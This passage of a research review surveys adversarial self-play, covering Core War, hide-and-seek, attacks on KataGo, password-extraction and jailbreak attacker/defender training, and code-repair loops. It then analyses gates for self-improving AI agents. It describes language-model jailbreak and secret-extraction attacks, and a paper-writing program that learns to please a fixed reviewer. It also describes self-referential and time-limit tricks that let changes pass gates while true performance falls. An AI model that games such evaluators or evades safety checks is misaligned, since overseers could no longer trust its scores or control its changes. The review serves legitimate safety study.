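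Kumar and colleagues then ran the method for many rounds from 96 different human-written warriors. They varied how many recent champions each new warrior had to face, from one to ten. To measure progress, they matched each champion one-on-one with 317 human warriors. The average share that the champions beat or tied rose over the rounds, however many recent champions the new warriors had to face, and one warrior reached 84.5 percent. The champions had not trained against these opponents, so the rise reflects global progress and not just success against ancestors.

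They also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among trios of champions. Lengthening the history from one champion to ten reduced the number of cycles by 77 percent. This reduction is partly built into the design, because with the longer history the search tries to find champions that beat all earlier ones, and if it always succeeded there could be no cycles. The 77 percent therefore mostly measures how often the search succeeded.

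More surprisingly, the champions in runs with a history of one often formed cycles but still became stronger against human-written warriors. Cycling and escalation can therefore happen in the same contest, as expected in a game with both a cyclic and a transitive part.

The warriors' behaviour converged in two ways. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its list of scores against the 317 human warriors. Within a run, this list changed less and less from round to round. Across the 96 runs, the lists became more alike, although the warriors' code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. However, the convergence is weak. It appears only in statistics over many runs, and on the curve they fitted, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

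The design itself tends to make behaviour settle. Old champions never adapt, and each round adds a new one to the set of opponents. The latest champion is one of two opponents in round 2 but one of ten in round 10, so the objective changes less each time, much as in fictitious play. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why behaviour changes less as a run goes on.

It does not explain why separate runs became more alike. The researchers call this largely unexpected and attribute it to a general-purpose style of play that attracts all the runs. A simpler possibility is that warriors' scores have less room to differ as the warriors get stronger. Two warriors that each beat 28 percent of the human warriors may beat different ones, but two that each beat 80 percent must have at least 60 percent of the human warriors as shared victims. The runs also used the same language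 model and the same way of sorting warriors. Comparing warriors of equal strength from early and late rounds, or using a different language model in each run, could help separate these explanations.

Kumar and colleagues suggest evolving many warriors at the same time, which would better test whether Core War settles when every opponent can respond.

### Hide-and-seek

Both sides did keep adapting in an earlier experiment at OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40 percent of each game. The hiders gained a point for each moment when no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers' score was the opposite. Neither team earned points for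 touching a box or a ramp.

The teams went through six strategies:

| Games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock the boxes in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
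| About 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to get onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter |

Baker and colleagues expected the race to end when the hiders locked the ramps, but the seekers then learned to ride boxes. They could do this only because of a quirk in the simulation, which let agents push themselves along even when they were not on the ground. The designers had not foreseen this, although they had written all of the simulation's rules.

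The same sequence of stages appeared in three separate runs, but depended on the training conditions. When Baker and colleagues varied the layout less from game to game, fewer stages appeared. When they updated the agents on much smaller batches of experience, the hiders never learned to lock the ramps.

This is escalation in the sense that each new strategy made the previous one inadequate. It is less clear how much general skill the agents gained. Baker and colleagues tested them separately on abilities such as navigation, construction and remembering hidden objects. On several tests, agents trained on hide-and-seek learned faster or ended up performing better than agents that started untrained, but the differences were not drastic.

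The last defence removes everything the seekers could use, which may be why no seventh strategy appeared. But the teams had not reached a balance. The hiders' score kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all.

### AlphaStar's league

The strategy game StarCraft II is more complex than hide-and-seek, with three playable races, hundreds of possible units and buildings, and many styles of play that beat one another. DeepMind's AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games, then trained in a league of opponents that its designers set up to prevent cycling. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster level, the top rank for human players.

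The league's *main agents* played against themselves and against saved copies of earlier league members, with more games against opponents that were hard to beat. Other agents, called *exploiters*, trained either to beat only the current main agents or to find weaknesses shared by the whole league. An exploiter did not have to be good at StarCraft in general. If it found a trick that worked, the main agents had to learn to counter it, and the league kept a copy of the exploiter, so they could lose to it again if they forgot how.

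Kumar and colleagues cite AlphaStar as earlier evidence that keeping past opponents reduces cycling. AlphaStar's rank on a public ladder also shows progress against people who took no part in its training. But ladder players try to win many games against many opponents, and few would spend months studying a single program, so the rank does not show how AlphaStar would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

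### Go programs and the opponents trained to beat them

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mostly by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against a copy of KataGo that could not adapt. Their best attacker won 97 percent of its games when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches ahead. KataGo needs about 64 visits per move to play at a superhuman level.

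Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker at Go. It beat KataGo by steering the game towards positions with a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo misjudged. Researchers call this a cyclic attack, where "cyclic" refers to the ring of stones, not to cycling between strategies.

There is also a cycle in the other sense: KataGo beats ordinary amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. A very weak strategy therefore beats one of the strongest, although cycles are rare among the strongest strategies in the spinning-top picture of Czarnecki and colleagues.

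In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to include positions based on the attack in 0.08 percent of the program's training games, and later in a few tenths of a percent. The new networks reliably beat the original attacker. The researchers then retrained attackers against the new networks. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the retrained attackers won 188 of 400 games against a network from May 2023. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the later work, gives results for the December 2023 network, and *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to May 2024.

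| KataGo network | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The rise in the last rows does not mean KataGo became easier to beat, because the attackers and the effort spent training them differed. Still, each new network met an attacker that often beat it. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network. An attacker that exploited it won 91 percent of games at 512 visits, after training with about 6 percent as much computing power as the network. The attacker won less often when KataGo searched further ahead.

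Tseng and colleagues then trained a defender against the latest attacker, trained an attacker against the new defender, and repeated this for nine rounds. The defender played 18 percent of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, so that it would still play normal Go well. In each round, the defender using 256 visits soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the attacker it was training against.

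They also matched attackers and defenders from different rounds. With at least 16 visits, new defenders typically beat all the earlier attackers, and new attackers did far better against earlier defenders than earlier attackers did against new defenders. We would expect this from escalation, and it resembles the time-shift tests on bacteria and phages. The defender's training data included games from every round, which may explain why it could still beat the old attackers. The attacker's new strategies worked against old defenders even though its training data did not include games from every round.

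In three of the rounds, the new attacker did poorly against the defender. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer, beat the defenders from those rounds as well, so the earlier attackers had probably failed to find the weakness. Against the final defender, the ninth attacker won 42 percent of games even at 65,536 visits, after training with 26 percent of the computing power used to train the defender.

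An attacker that had never played any of the intermediate defenders provided a fairer test of global progress. It won 81 percent of games against the final defender at 512 visits, with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4 percent, and more training stopped helping. The first attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat.

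One suspected cause was the type of neural network that KataGo and most similar programs use, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a strong Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. A retrained attacker beat it in 78 percent of games at 65,536 visits. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays its equal may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

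Defending against any one attacker took little computing power. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. But each defence worked mainly against the attack it was built for, and humans who learned the attacks could carry out several of them by hand.

### Language models that write the players

Language models can change a player's whole strategy in one step by rewriting its program. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, used this in a chase game between a fast car that turns slowly and a slower opponent that can turn at once. A model wrote 250 programs for each side, and the researchers compared four ways of guiding it:

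- *Hill-climbing* kept one program per side and asked the model to improve it using the result of the last match.
- *Novelty search* kept every program that differed enough from the others, however badly it played.
- *Quality-diversity search* kept programs that were new, and replaced an old program if a similar one played better.
- The *control* asked for new programs without telling the model how the old ones had done.

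Quality-diversity search found the best combination of strength and variety, and was the only method to produce strong programs for both sides. But the difference in strength between the methods' best programs could have been due to chance, and hill-climbing found the highest-rated program for the slower side. Even the control produced good pursuers, perhaps because textbooks and public code already contain solutions to this kind of problem. The chase game is therefore weak evidence that competition improved the programs.

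Dharna and colleagues found a clearer effect in a game where an attacker tries to get a secret password out of a language model. They first let only the attackers evolve, against seven fixed levels of defence. All three methods that used feedback found attackers that beat the first six levels, while the control never beat the fifth or sixth. No method beat the seventh, which combines several earlier defences that different attackers could beat separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, generated the attacks, so a stronger model might beat this level.

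They then kept 18 successful attackers fixed and let the defenders evolve. Within ten attempts, the model had written defences that stopped all 18 and still answered harmless questions. Even the control produced such defences. Dharna and colleagues conclude that automated self-play would probably close such holes as soon as it found them.

The Go studies are a reason to doubt this. Defences against known attackers took few resources and worked well there too, until someone trained a new attacker. The attackers in the password game could not respond to the new defences, so the result shows that a fixed set of attacks is easy to block, but not that a race between attackers and defenders would end.

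*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) let attack and defence programs respond to each other over eight generations, for a driving system and a humanoid robot. New attacks overcame earlier defences, new defences recovered part of what had been lost, and some failures persisted however the defence changed. One run per robot, over so few generations, is too little evidence to tell whether this was the start of a long escalation or part of a cycle.

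### One model in both roles

Developers usually make a language model safer by collecting prompts that get harmful answers out of it and then training it to refuse them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead trained one model to play both attacker and defender, with a second model judging each exchange. The defender lost points for harmful answers, but also for refusing harmless requests, since otherwise it could win by refusing everything.

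Liu and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of this game, a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every possible prompt safely. If a refusal scores zero for the defender and a harmful answer scores less than zero, the defender can guarantee itself zero by always refusing, so it must get at least zero at equilibrium. If some prompt led to a harmful answer, the attacker would do better by switching to that prompt, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

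The theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and results on learning in zero-sum games give good reason to doubt that it does so automatically. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. The theorem also defines a safe answer as whatever the judge scores as safe.

During training, the attacker succeeded less and less often as the defender improved. A defender trained only on a fixed set of attacks quickly became almost perfect against them but did worse on new ones. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 74 percent of the time against the original 14-billion-parameter model, 51 percent after training on fixed attacks and 37 percent after self-play.

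Attackers also came to rely on a narrow set of tactics when the defender was fixed. Eighty-six percent of their attacks used the same tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30 percent against a defender that adapted. An attacker can repeat a tactic that works until the defender adapts to it, and then has to look for another.

Other people's attack programs, which adjust to the model they are attacking, still sometimes succeeded against models trained through self-play. Across three model sizes and three such programs, self-play reduced the attack success rate by an average of 31 percent in relative terms. Against the 14-billion-parameter model, the most successful program's rate fell from 76 to 66 percent.

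Paulus and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, retested the method of Liu and colleagues with four adaptive attackers. The attackers succeeded between 45 and 62 percent of the time against an original Qwen model and between 23 and 41 percent after training with that method. Against a model trained with Paulus and colleagues' own method, which also trains attacker and defender together, the attackers succeeded between 7 and 25 percent of the time. The comparison comes from a competing team, and one of the four attackers was its own. Both methods made the model safer, but neither brought it near the equilibrium in the theorem, where no attack would succeed.

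### When both sides improve at the wrong thing

Self-play can also make both roles better at competing with each other without making either more useful. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to put bugs into working programs and to fix them. Automated tests checked that each bug broke the program and that each fix repaired it. The bug-writer scored best when the fixer succeeded in some of its four attempts but not all, which rewarded harder bugs as the fixer improved, but not bugs that were impossible to fix.

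By the usual signs the training worked, and the bug-writer and fixer each improved against the other. Choi and colleagues found that later bugs were harder for a frozen fixer, and that later fixers repaired more of the bugs written by a frozen bug-writer.

They then tested the fixer on 127 programming tasks with bugs from people, from two language models (one was the fixer's own starting version), and from people who had edited a model's faulty code. Performance rose at first and later fell, most clearly on the bugs that people had written or edited. The tests showed whether a bug broke a program, but not whether anyone would make such a mistake. The bug-writer had drifted towards difficult bugs that rarely occur in practice, and the fixer had adapted to them.

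Despite the decline from its peak, the model was still better after self-play than before. Averaged over the four sources, it fixed 29.1 percent of bugs, up from 25.8 percent before training. However, Choi and colleagues used separate tasks to choose which saved version of the model to test, so this score may leave out some of the late decline.

Their remedy was a reference set of 900 bugs from the same four kinds of source. The fixer trained on some of these alongside the invented bugs, and the bug-writer earned extra points for inventing bugs that resembled them. Each change alone helped only a little, with the first raising the average to 29.5 percent and the second to 30.9 percent. Together they raised it to 36.1 percent, perhaps because the first keeps the fixer practicing on reference bugs while the second keeps the invented bugs similar to them.

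Most of the gain was on the bugs from the two language models. On human-written bugs, the fix rate rose only from 63.7 to 65.0 percent, a difference of less than two bugs out of 127. The experiment supports the claim that a loop can drift from its purpose more strongly than it supports the claim that a reference set restores performance on human mistakes.

### Which features go with which outcome

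The experiments differ in so many ways that comparing their results directly can mislead. The table shows what each contest allowed and how it turned out.

| Contest | Who adapted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Core War | New warriors, but not old champions | Slowing improvement, fewer cycles with more history, weak convergence |
| Hide-and-seek | Both teams | Escalation through six strategies |
| StarCraft II | Main agents and exploiters, but not saved copies | Escalation to top human level |
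| Go, nine rounds | Attacker and defender in turn | Escalation, with no secure defence |
| Password game | One side at a time | Attackers stagnated at the seventh level, and defenders blocked all the fixed attacks |
| Robot security | Both sides | Alternating wins, too short to classify |
| Safety training | One model in both roles | Attacks succeeded less often but did not stop |
| Code repair | One model in both roles | Escalation inside the loop, decline on realistic bugs |

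Escalation continues only if the opponent also adapts. The most consistent pattern is that a learner usually beats a fixed opponent quickly, then faces little pressure to improve and often does badly against other opponents. This happened to the Core War specialists, the safety models trained on fixed attacks and the KataGo networks trained on hand-written positions.

Escalation also requires strategies that haven't yet been found. Hide-and-seek has a small set of objects, and the hiders eventually locked all of them. Go has fixed rules and a finite board, so perfect play exists and no race can go on forever, but nine rounds did not come close to exhausting the possible attacks. The size of a strategy space relative to the effort spent searching it is therefore a better guide to how long a race will last than whether the space is finite. None of the experiments varied size alone, though hide-and-seek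 came close, since more varied layouts produced more stages.

Keeping old opponents is the best-supported defence against cycling, because Kumar and colleagues tested it by changing only the length of the opponent history. But keeping them can only prevent old strategies from returning. The final Go defender beat all nine attackers it had trained against and still lost many games to new ones.

Diversity makes it easier to find new strategies, which can help a learner get unstuck or keep an arms race going. Removing it made the search for Core War warriors worse, but in the chase game the effect on the best programs was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference may come from how hard each problem is, since diversity matters less when the language model can already produce a good solution.

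Outside data affects what the improvement is good for. In code repair, the contest between bug-writer and fixer kept producing harder bugs and better fixes, and only the realistic bugs revealed the drift. The choice of data also matters. When Choi and colleagues used only human-written bugs as the reference set, the model fixed 67.5 percent of such bugs, its best result on them, but only about 11 percent of the bugs from the two language models, roughly half the share it fixed with the mixed set.

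## Can a gate keep accepting improvements without accepting a harmful one?

In the code-repair experiment, the gate was an automated test that every bug and every fix had to pass. The test worked as its designers intended, but the training still drifted towards bugs that rarely occur in practice. Even occasional errors in a gate can matter over a long loop, because the loop adopts the changes that pass, including every useless or harmful one that the gate mistook for an improvement.

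### How a gate becomes an opponent

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposed changes are improvements, and that a gate accepts 90 percent of the improvements and 5 percent of the other changes. It accepts 9 improvements and about 50 other changes. Roughly five in six accepted changes do not help, even though the gate classified 95 percent of the proposals correctly.

Some of these errors are due to chance. If a coding agent has an even chance of solving each of 100 benchmark tasks, its score varies by about 5 points from run to run. The best of 100 equally good variants will then score about 62, and a loop that keeps the highest score will record a gain of 12 points even though the agent has not improved.

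Other errors recur in every round. If a reviewer overrates confident prose, programs that write more confident prose survive, the next proposals build on them, and the trait accumulates even if nobody is trying to fool the reviewer. A gate can therefore act as an opponent without adapting, much as the frozen copy of KataGo did for the attackers that learned its weaknesses.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, ran a loop of this kind with a program that wrote scientific papers and a fixed language-model reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set. On papers by humans, half of which a conference had rejected, its decisions matched the conference's about 78 percent of the time. No human judged the 75 papers, so they may have been good, but more likely the writing program had learned what this reviewer would accept.

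### Benchmarks in place of proofs

The original Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites its own code, has the strictest gate. It accepts a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite will be useful. Nobody knows how to obtain such proofs for complex learning systems, so recent versions use evidence instead.

As Iacob and colleagues describe it, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own code, and ranks them by their scores on a benchmark. The Huxley Gödel Machine changes how the search picks which agent to edit next. An agent's own score turns out to be a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so the search pools the results of the agent and all its descendants:

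successes in the whole family ÷ attempts in the whole family.

If an agent solves 10 of 20 tasks and three descendants solve 18 of 20 each, the agent's success rate is 50 percent, but the combined rate for the family of four is 80 percent. The search can therefore keep building on an edit that brought no immediate gain but made later edits better.

Pooling more results reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct errors that the benchmark makes every time. Neither machine limits the total number of mistakes over a run. In a blog post, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues compare such an agent to a student who studies only for one exam. Their long runs with a fixed test stalled because every candidate eventually looked about equally good.

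### Sharing out a total error

If a gate has a 5 percent chance of passing a useless change, and a loop tests 100 useless changes, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4 percent. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) controls this with an error budget. The total probability of wrongly accepting a change is set in advance, and the gate divides it among all its tests.

Their gate compares the average score of the candidate with that of the current system on a stated distribution of tasks. Adopting a candidate whose true average is no higher counts as an error, so useless changes count as well as harmful ones. Let *α*ₙ be the highest probability with which such a candidate can pass test *n*, whatever happened in earlier tests. The probability that any of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance that the gate ever makes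 an error is at most

*α*₁ + *α*₂ + *α*₃ + …

If this sum is 0.05, then with a probability of at least 95 percent, every change that the loop ever adopts is a real improvement. The loop can go on forever, as long as the shares shrink fast enough. One of the schedules that Wu and colleagues give is

*α*ₙ = 0.05 × 6/(π²*n*²),

which adds up to 0.05 because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6.

Smaller shares require more evidence. In each trial, both versions attempt the same randomly chosen task, and the gate records the difference between their scores, which lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray by chance, *m* trials with an average difference of *d* are enough if

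*m* > 2 ln(1/*α*ₙ) / *d*².

For an observed gain of 5 percentage points, *d* is 0.05.

| Test | Share of the error budget | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 2,800 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 6,500 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 10,200 |
| 1,000th | 0.000003% | 13,800 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of tests adds only about 3,700 trials, so a long loop is practical if its gains stay large. Certifying an observed gain of 1 point takes 25 times as many trials as certifying one of 5 points, or about 70,000 on the first test. Most systems probably become harder to improve as they get better, and smaller gains would raise the number of trials much more than the shrinking error shares do.

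An engineer should also plan for more trials than the table lists. If the true gain is 5 points, the observed gain will be smaller about half the time, and the candidate will then fail. According to a formula that Wu and colleagues derive, about 9,200 trials on the first test and 20,700 on the hundredth are enough for a 90 percent chance of passing.

The schedule matters less. If engineers know there will be exactly 100 tests, they can give each test an equal share, 0.05 percent. At an observed gain of 5 points, this takes about 610,000 trials in total, compared with 860,000 under the shrinking schedule. The shrinking schedule is useful mainly when nobody knows how long the loop will run.

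The guarantee requires engineers to fix the candidate and the test before they collect the evidence, use fresh random trials each time, and count failed attempts as well as successful ones. The system must also be unable to rewrite the code that runs the test. Fresh trials protect the gate against luck, because a candidate that scored well by chance during the search has to score well again.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea by choosing settings for a program that computes integrals, a small problem where they knew the right answers. A gate that adopted any proposal that did better on eight sample tasks made at least one error in 76.5 percent of 2,000 simulated runs, each with 40 rounds of proposals. On an image-recognition system, their own gate accepted one new version and then rejected another trained from it. These two decisions show that the procedure can run, but they are too few to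 show that its error rate holds over a long loop.

The statistical methods are older than self-improving agents, and Wu and colleagues credit them to a 2021 paper by Feng and others on updates to medical prediction models. That paper describes "bio-creep", in which regulators approve a series of updates that are each only slightly worse than the last, until the model is much worse than the original. Requiring each update to be strictly better than the current version prevents this.

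### Stopping a test early

The trial counts above are valid only if the engineer fixes the number of trials in advance. Checking after every hundred trials and stopping at the first pass gives a useless candidate many chances to pass by luck. An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error rate no matter how often the engineer checks.

One such test works like a series of bets. The gate starts with an imaginary dollar and bets a fixed fraction *λ* of its money on the candidate in every trial. A score difference of *X* multiplies the money by 1 + *λX*. The gate accepts the candidate if the money ever reaches 1/*α* dollars. If the candidate is no better than the current system, the money does not grow on average, and Ville's inequality then implies that the gate accepts it with probability at most *α*. With the shares above, the target is $33 on the first test and about $329,000 on the hundredth.

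This can take far fewer trials. Suppose the candidate alone solves 15 percent of tasks, the current system alone solves 10 percent, and they get the same result on the rest. With *λ* = 0.2, the money typically reaches the two targets after about 700 and 2,500 trials. Hoeffding's bound requires about four times as many because it allows for the two versions disagreeing on every task.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds such gates into an agent called SEA. SEA never changes its underlying language model. It can change only which short strategy instructions it uses and the harness around the model, such as its prompts, tools and step limits. Each decision produces a certificate that records the outcome and how much of the error budget the decision used.

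The theorems behind these certificates assume that the data and the evaluator come from outside the agent, but a self-improving agent helps to produce both. Whether the guarantees still hold in that case is, in Sengupta's words, an "open conjecture". The experiments do not settle the question. In single runs on 52 software tasks, the full set of mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These runs left out the gate for harness edits because it took too long, so the gains are not evidence that this gate works.

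### What a certificate leaves out

An error budget limits the risk of accepting a change because of luck, but it doesn't protect against a wrong objective. If a reviewer overrates confident prose, a new version can score higher by writing more confidently. Ten thousand fresh trials can confirm that the average score rose, but not that the writing improved. More evidence makes this problem worse if it persuades engineers to trust the score more.

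Averages can also hide rare disasters. Suppose a change raises an agent's success rate by 5 points but makes it delete a customer's database once in 100,000 tasks. The chance that no deletion occurs in 10,200 trials is about 90 percent. Even if one occurs, the test counts it as a single failed task. To show with 95 percent confidence that deletions happen less than once in 100,000 tasks, the engineers would need about 300,000 trials without a deletion.

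The certificate also covers only the distribution of tasks in the test. Engineers have to repeat the test when real opponents adapt, as they would with any fixed set of test opponents. An update that a filter company correctly accepted in March might be harmful by April.

A gate that rejects everything never accepts a harmful change, so an error budget is useful only if the gate also keeps accepting good ones.

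### Bounded risk and continued acceptance

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that many gates cannot do both. Let *δ*ₙ be the probability that an unsafe change passes at step *n*, and *t*ₙ the probability that a safe one does. Scrivens requires the sum of all the *δ*ₙ to be finite, which bounds the total risk, and the sum of all the *t*ₙ to be infinite, so that the gate never stops accepting safe changes. (A safe change need not be an improvement, so this second requirement is weaker than it sounds.)

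The argument assumes that the gate judges each change by a set of measured features, and that no pattern of features occurs only among safe changes. In the simplest case, no pattern is more than 20 times as common among safe changes as among unsafe ones. Then *t*ₙ, the chance of accepting a safe change at step *n*, is at most 20 times *δ*ₙ, the chance of accepting an unsafe one, whichever patterns the gate accepts. If the *δ*ₙ add up to a total risk of 0.05, the *t*ₙ add up to at most 1. The gate will therefore accept at most one safe change on average, even if someone proposes one at every step forever.

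In general, a few patterns might be hundreds or millions of times as common among safe changes. Scrivens uses Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, to show that

*t*ₙ ≤ *C* *δ*ₙ^*β*,

where *C* is a constant and *β* is less than 1. If the risk falls at least as fast as 1/*n*^*p* for some *p* above 1, and extreme patterns are rare enough, one can choose *β* so that *pβ* is also above 1. The sum of the *t*ₙ is then finite.

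Scrivens also calculates how much a gate can accept in a finite number of steps. If the feature follows a bell curve for both kinds of change, with the averages one standard deviation apart, and the *δ*ₙ add up to 1, then the *t*ₙ add up to at most 9 over 100 steps, 33 over 10,000 and 87 over a million.

Scrivens acknowledges an exception. If the risk falls very slowly, for example as 1/(*n*(ln *n*)²), a gate may be able to meet both requirements in the long run, though the limits for a finite number of steps still apply.

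In Scrivens's model, the gate's evidence has to stay the same because the overlap between safe and unsafe changes has a fixed limit. Wu and colleagues' gate instead runs more trials on later tests. In the example where the versions disagree on a quarter of tasks, 2,800 trials put the average result for a 5-point gain about 5 standard deviations above the result for no gain, and 10,200 trials put it about 10 above. If good candidates keep offering gains of at least 5 points, the gate can accept most of them forever and keep its total error below 5 percent. This result is consistent with the theorem but greatly narrows what the theorem rules out. The theorem applies to a reviewer that reads every change once, and to safety properties that nobody can measure better by running more trials.

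Scrivens recommends gates that prove a change safe. The example is a controller that steers a vehicle or robot past obstacles. If the current controller always stays at least a distance *m* from any obstacle, and changing its parameters by one unit moves its path by at most *L*, then any change smaller than *m*/*L* is safe. This gate never accepts an unsafe change, and it can keep accepting some changes indefinitely.

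The gate is still a rule that accepts or rejects a change according to a measured feature, in this case the change's size. The theorem does not apply because no unsafe change is small enough to be accepted, so safe and unsafe changes no longer overlap. Engineers therefore need to find a feature that separates safe changes from unsafe ones, whether they call the gate a classifier or a verifier.

Such a gate also accepts only controllers close to the original one, so an endless series of acceptances may bring very little improvement unless someone proves a new controller safe and starts again from there. For a language model with the dimensions of a 7-billion-parameter model, Scrivens's bound allows about two steps of fine-tuning.

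On GPT-2, a much smaller model, all 50 changes inside the limit were safe, but so were 92 of 100 changes outside it. "Safe" meant only that the model did not become too much worse at predicting text, and *L* was an estimate rather than a proven bound, so these results are far from proving that a modified model will not do anything dangerous.

### A change that defeats its own gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a different limit by treating agents as computer programs. They show that, for programs in general, no automatic gate can always finish while accepting every improvement and rejecting every other change.

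The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a perfect gate exists and the current program scores 0. Someone then proposes a program that works as follows:

1. Run the gate on this program itself.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

Suppose a program scores 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate must then either accept a program that is no improvement or reject one that scores 1. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code, as this one does.

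Moser and colleagues show that several obvious remedies fail. A gate that flips coins and errs at most a third of the time is impossible too, because an ordinary program could try every sequence of coin flips and take the majority answer. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find but does not remove it. Asking only for some improvement from a list of proposals also fails, because the program that writes the list can include the same trick.

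They acknowledge that the mathematics is not new and that the basic result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no program can decide every interesting question about what other programs do. Their theorem is also a worst-case result that one impossible candidate is enough to prove, so it does not show how often a real gate will fail. A gate can still avoid one kind of error completely. Schmidhuber's proof-based machine would never accept a bad change if its proofs were sound, but it would miss infinitely many good ones.

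Real loops have time limits, and these restore a guarantee. Suppose the score counts only what a program does within *T* steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, each generated within a limited time. The gate can then run every candidate and pick one that scores higher, if there is one. The trick above no longer works, because a candidate that ran the whole gate would exceed its own time limit and score 0.

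But this guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls. The current program starts by solving every task correctly but too slowly to count. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. With six tasks, the results are:

| Updates accepted | Solved within the time limit | Solved with unlimited time |
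|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

No program here refers to itself or is designed to trick the gate. This result is more relevant to real systems than the impossibility theorem, since almost every benchmark has a time limit and a proposer can easily trade slow successes for fast ones. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional retests with a longer limit. A proposer that adapted to the retest schedule might still cause drift between retests, and their paper leaves open how fast that drift would be.

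### Letting the evaluator improve

Iacob and colleagues respond to the problem of a fixed test by improving the evaluator along with the agents it judges. An evaluator that could change at any time would be dangerous, since it might simply become more lenient. Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, therefore changes its evaluators only at set points. It works in periods called epochs:

1. Freeze the current evaluator and use it to score agents throughout the epoch.
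2. Meanwhile, let the search produce new evaluators as well as new agents.
3. At the end of the epoch, compare the evaluators on an *anchor*, a fixed set of cases with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
4. If a new evaluator scores higher than the current one, install it and erase every score that depended on the old one.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy instead of its raw score. An evaluator that is right on 85 of 100 cases gets about 0.78, while one that is right on 9 of 10 gets only about 0.64, because ten cases are weak evidence.

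Erasing the old scores prevents the search from mixing scores from two evaluators. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, a new evaluator barely changed the ranking of agents. Agents need new scores after the old ones are erased, so the system makes each epoch about twice as long as the last. This keeps the number of repeated scores to at most twice the number of evaluations in the whole run.

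The main result comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks where coding agents could already run tests. The Red Queen system added a code reviewer that improved during the search, and was compared with a Huxley-style search that had a fixed evaluator. On tasks that neither search had used, Red Queen's best coder passed 82.1 percent, against 75.0 percent for the best coder from the Huxley-style search. Both coders used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, which passed 68.8 percent without either search's improvements.

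There were only 28 of these tasks, so the difference is 23 solved against 21. Even if the Red Queen coder solved everything the other did plus two more, a result at least this good would occur by luck one time in four, according to the exact test that Wu and colleagues use. On Polyglot, another coding benchmark, the difference was 71.7 against 69.9 percent, or three tasks out of 166. Both results favor the Red Queen coder, but neither would pass an error-budget gate.

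It is also unclear whether the reviewer's judgments caused the gain on DeepSWE. Every reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80 percent of the code changes that failed the tests, and Iacob and colleagues say these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. Yet the best coder appeared after only three of the eleven replacements, when one of these lenient reviewers was in place. Improving the reviewer may have helped in another way, since 83 percent of the accepted code edits changed either both the coder and the reviewer or parts they shared.

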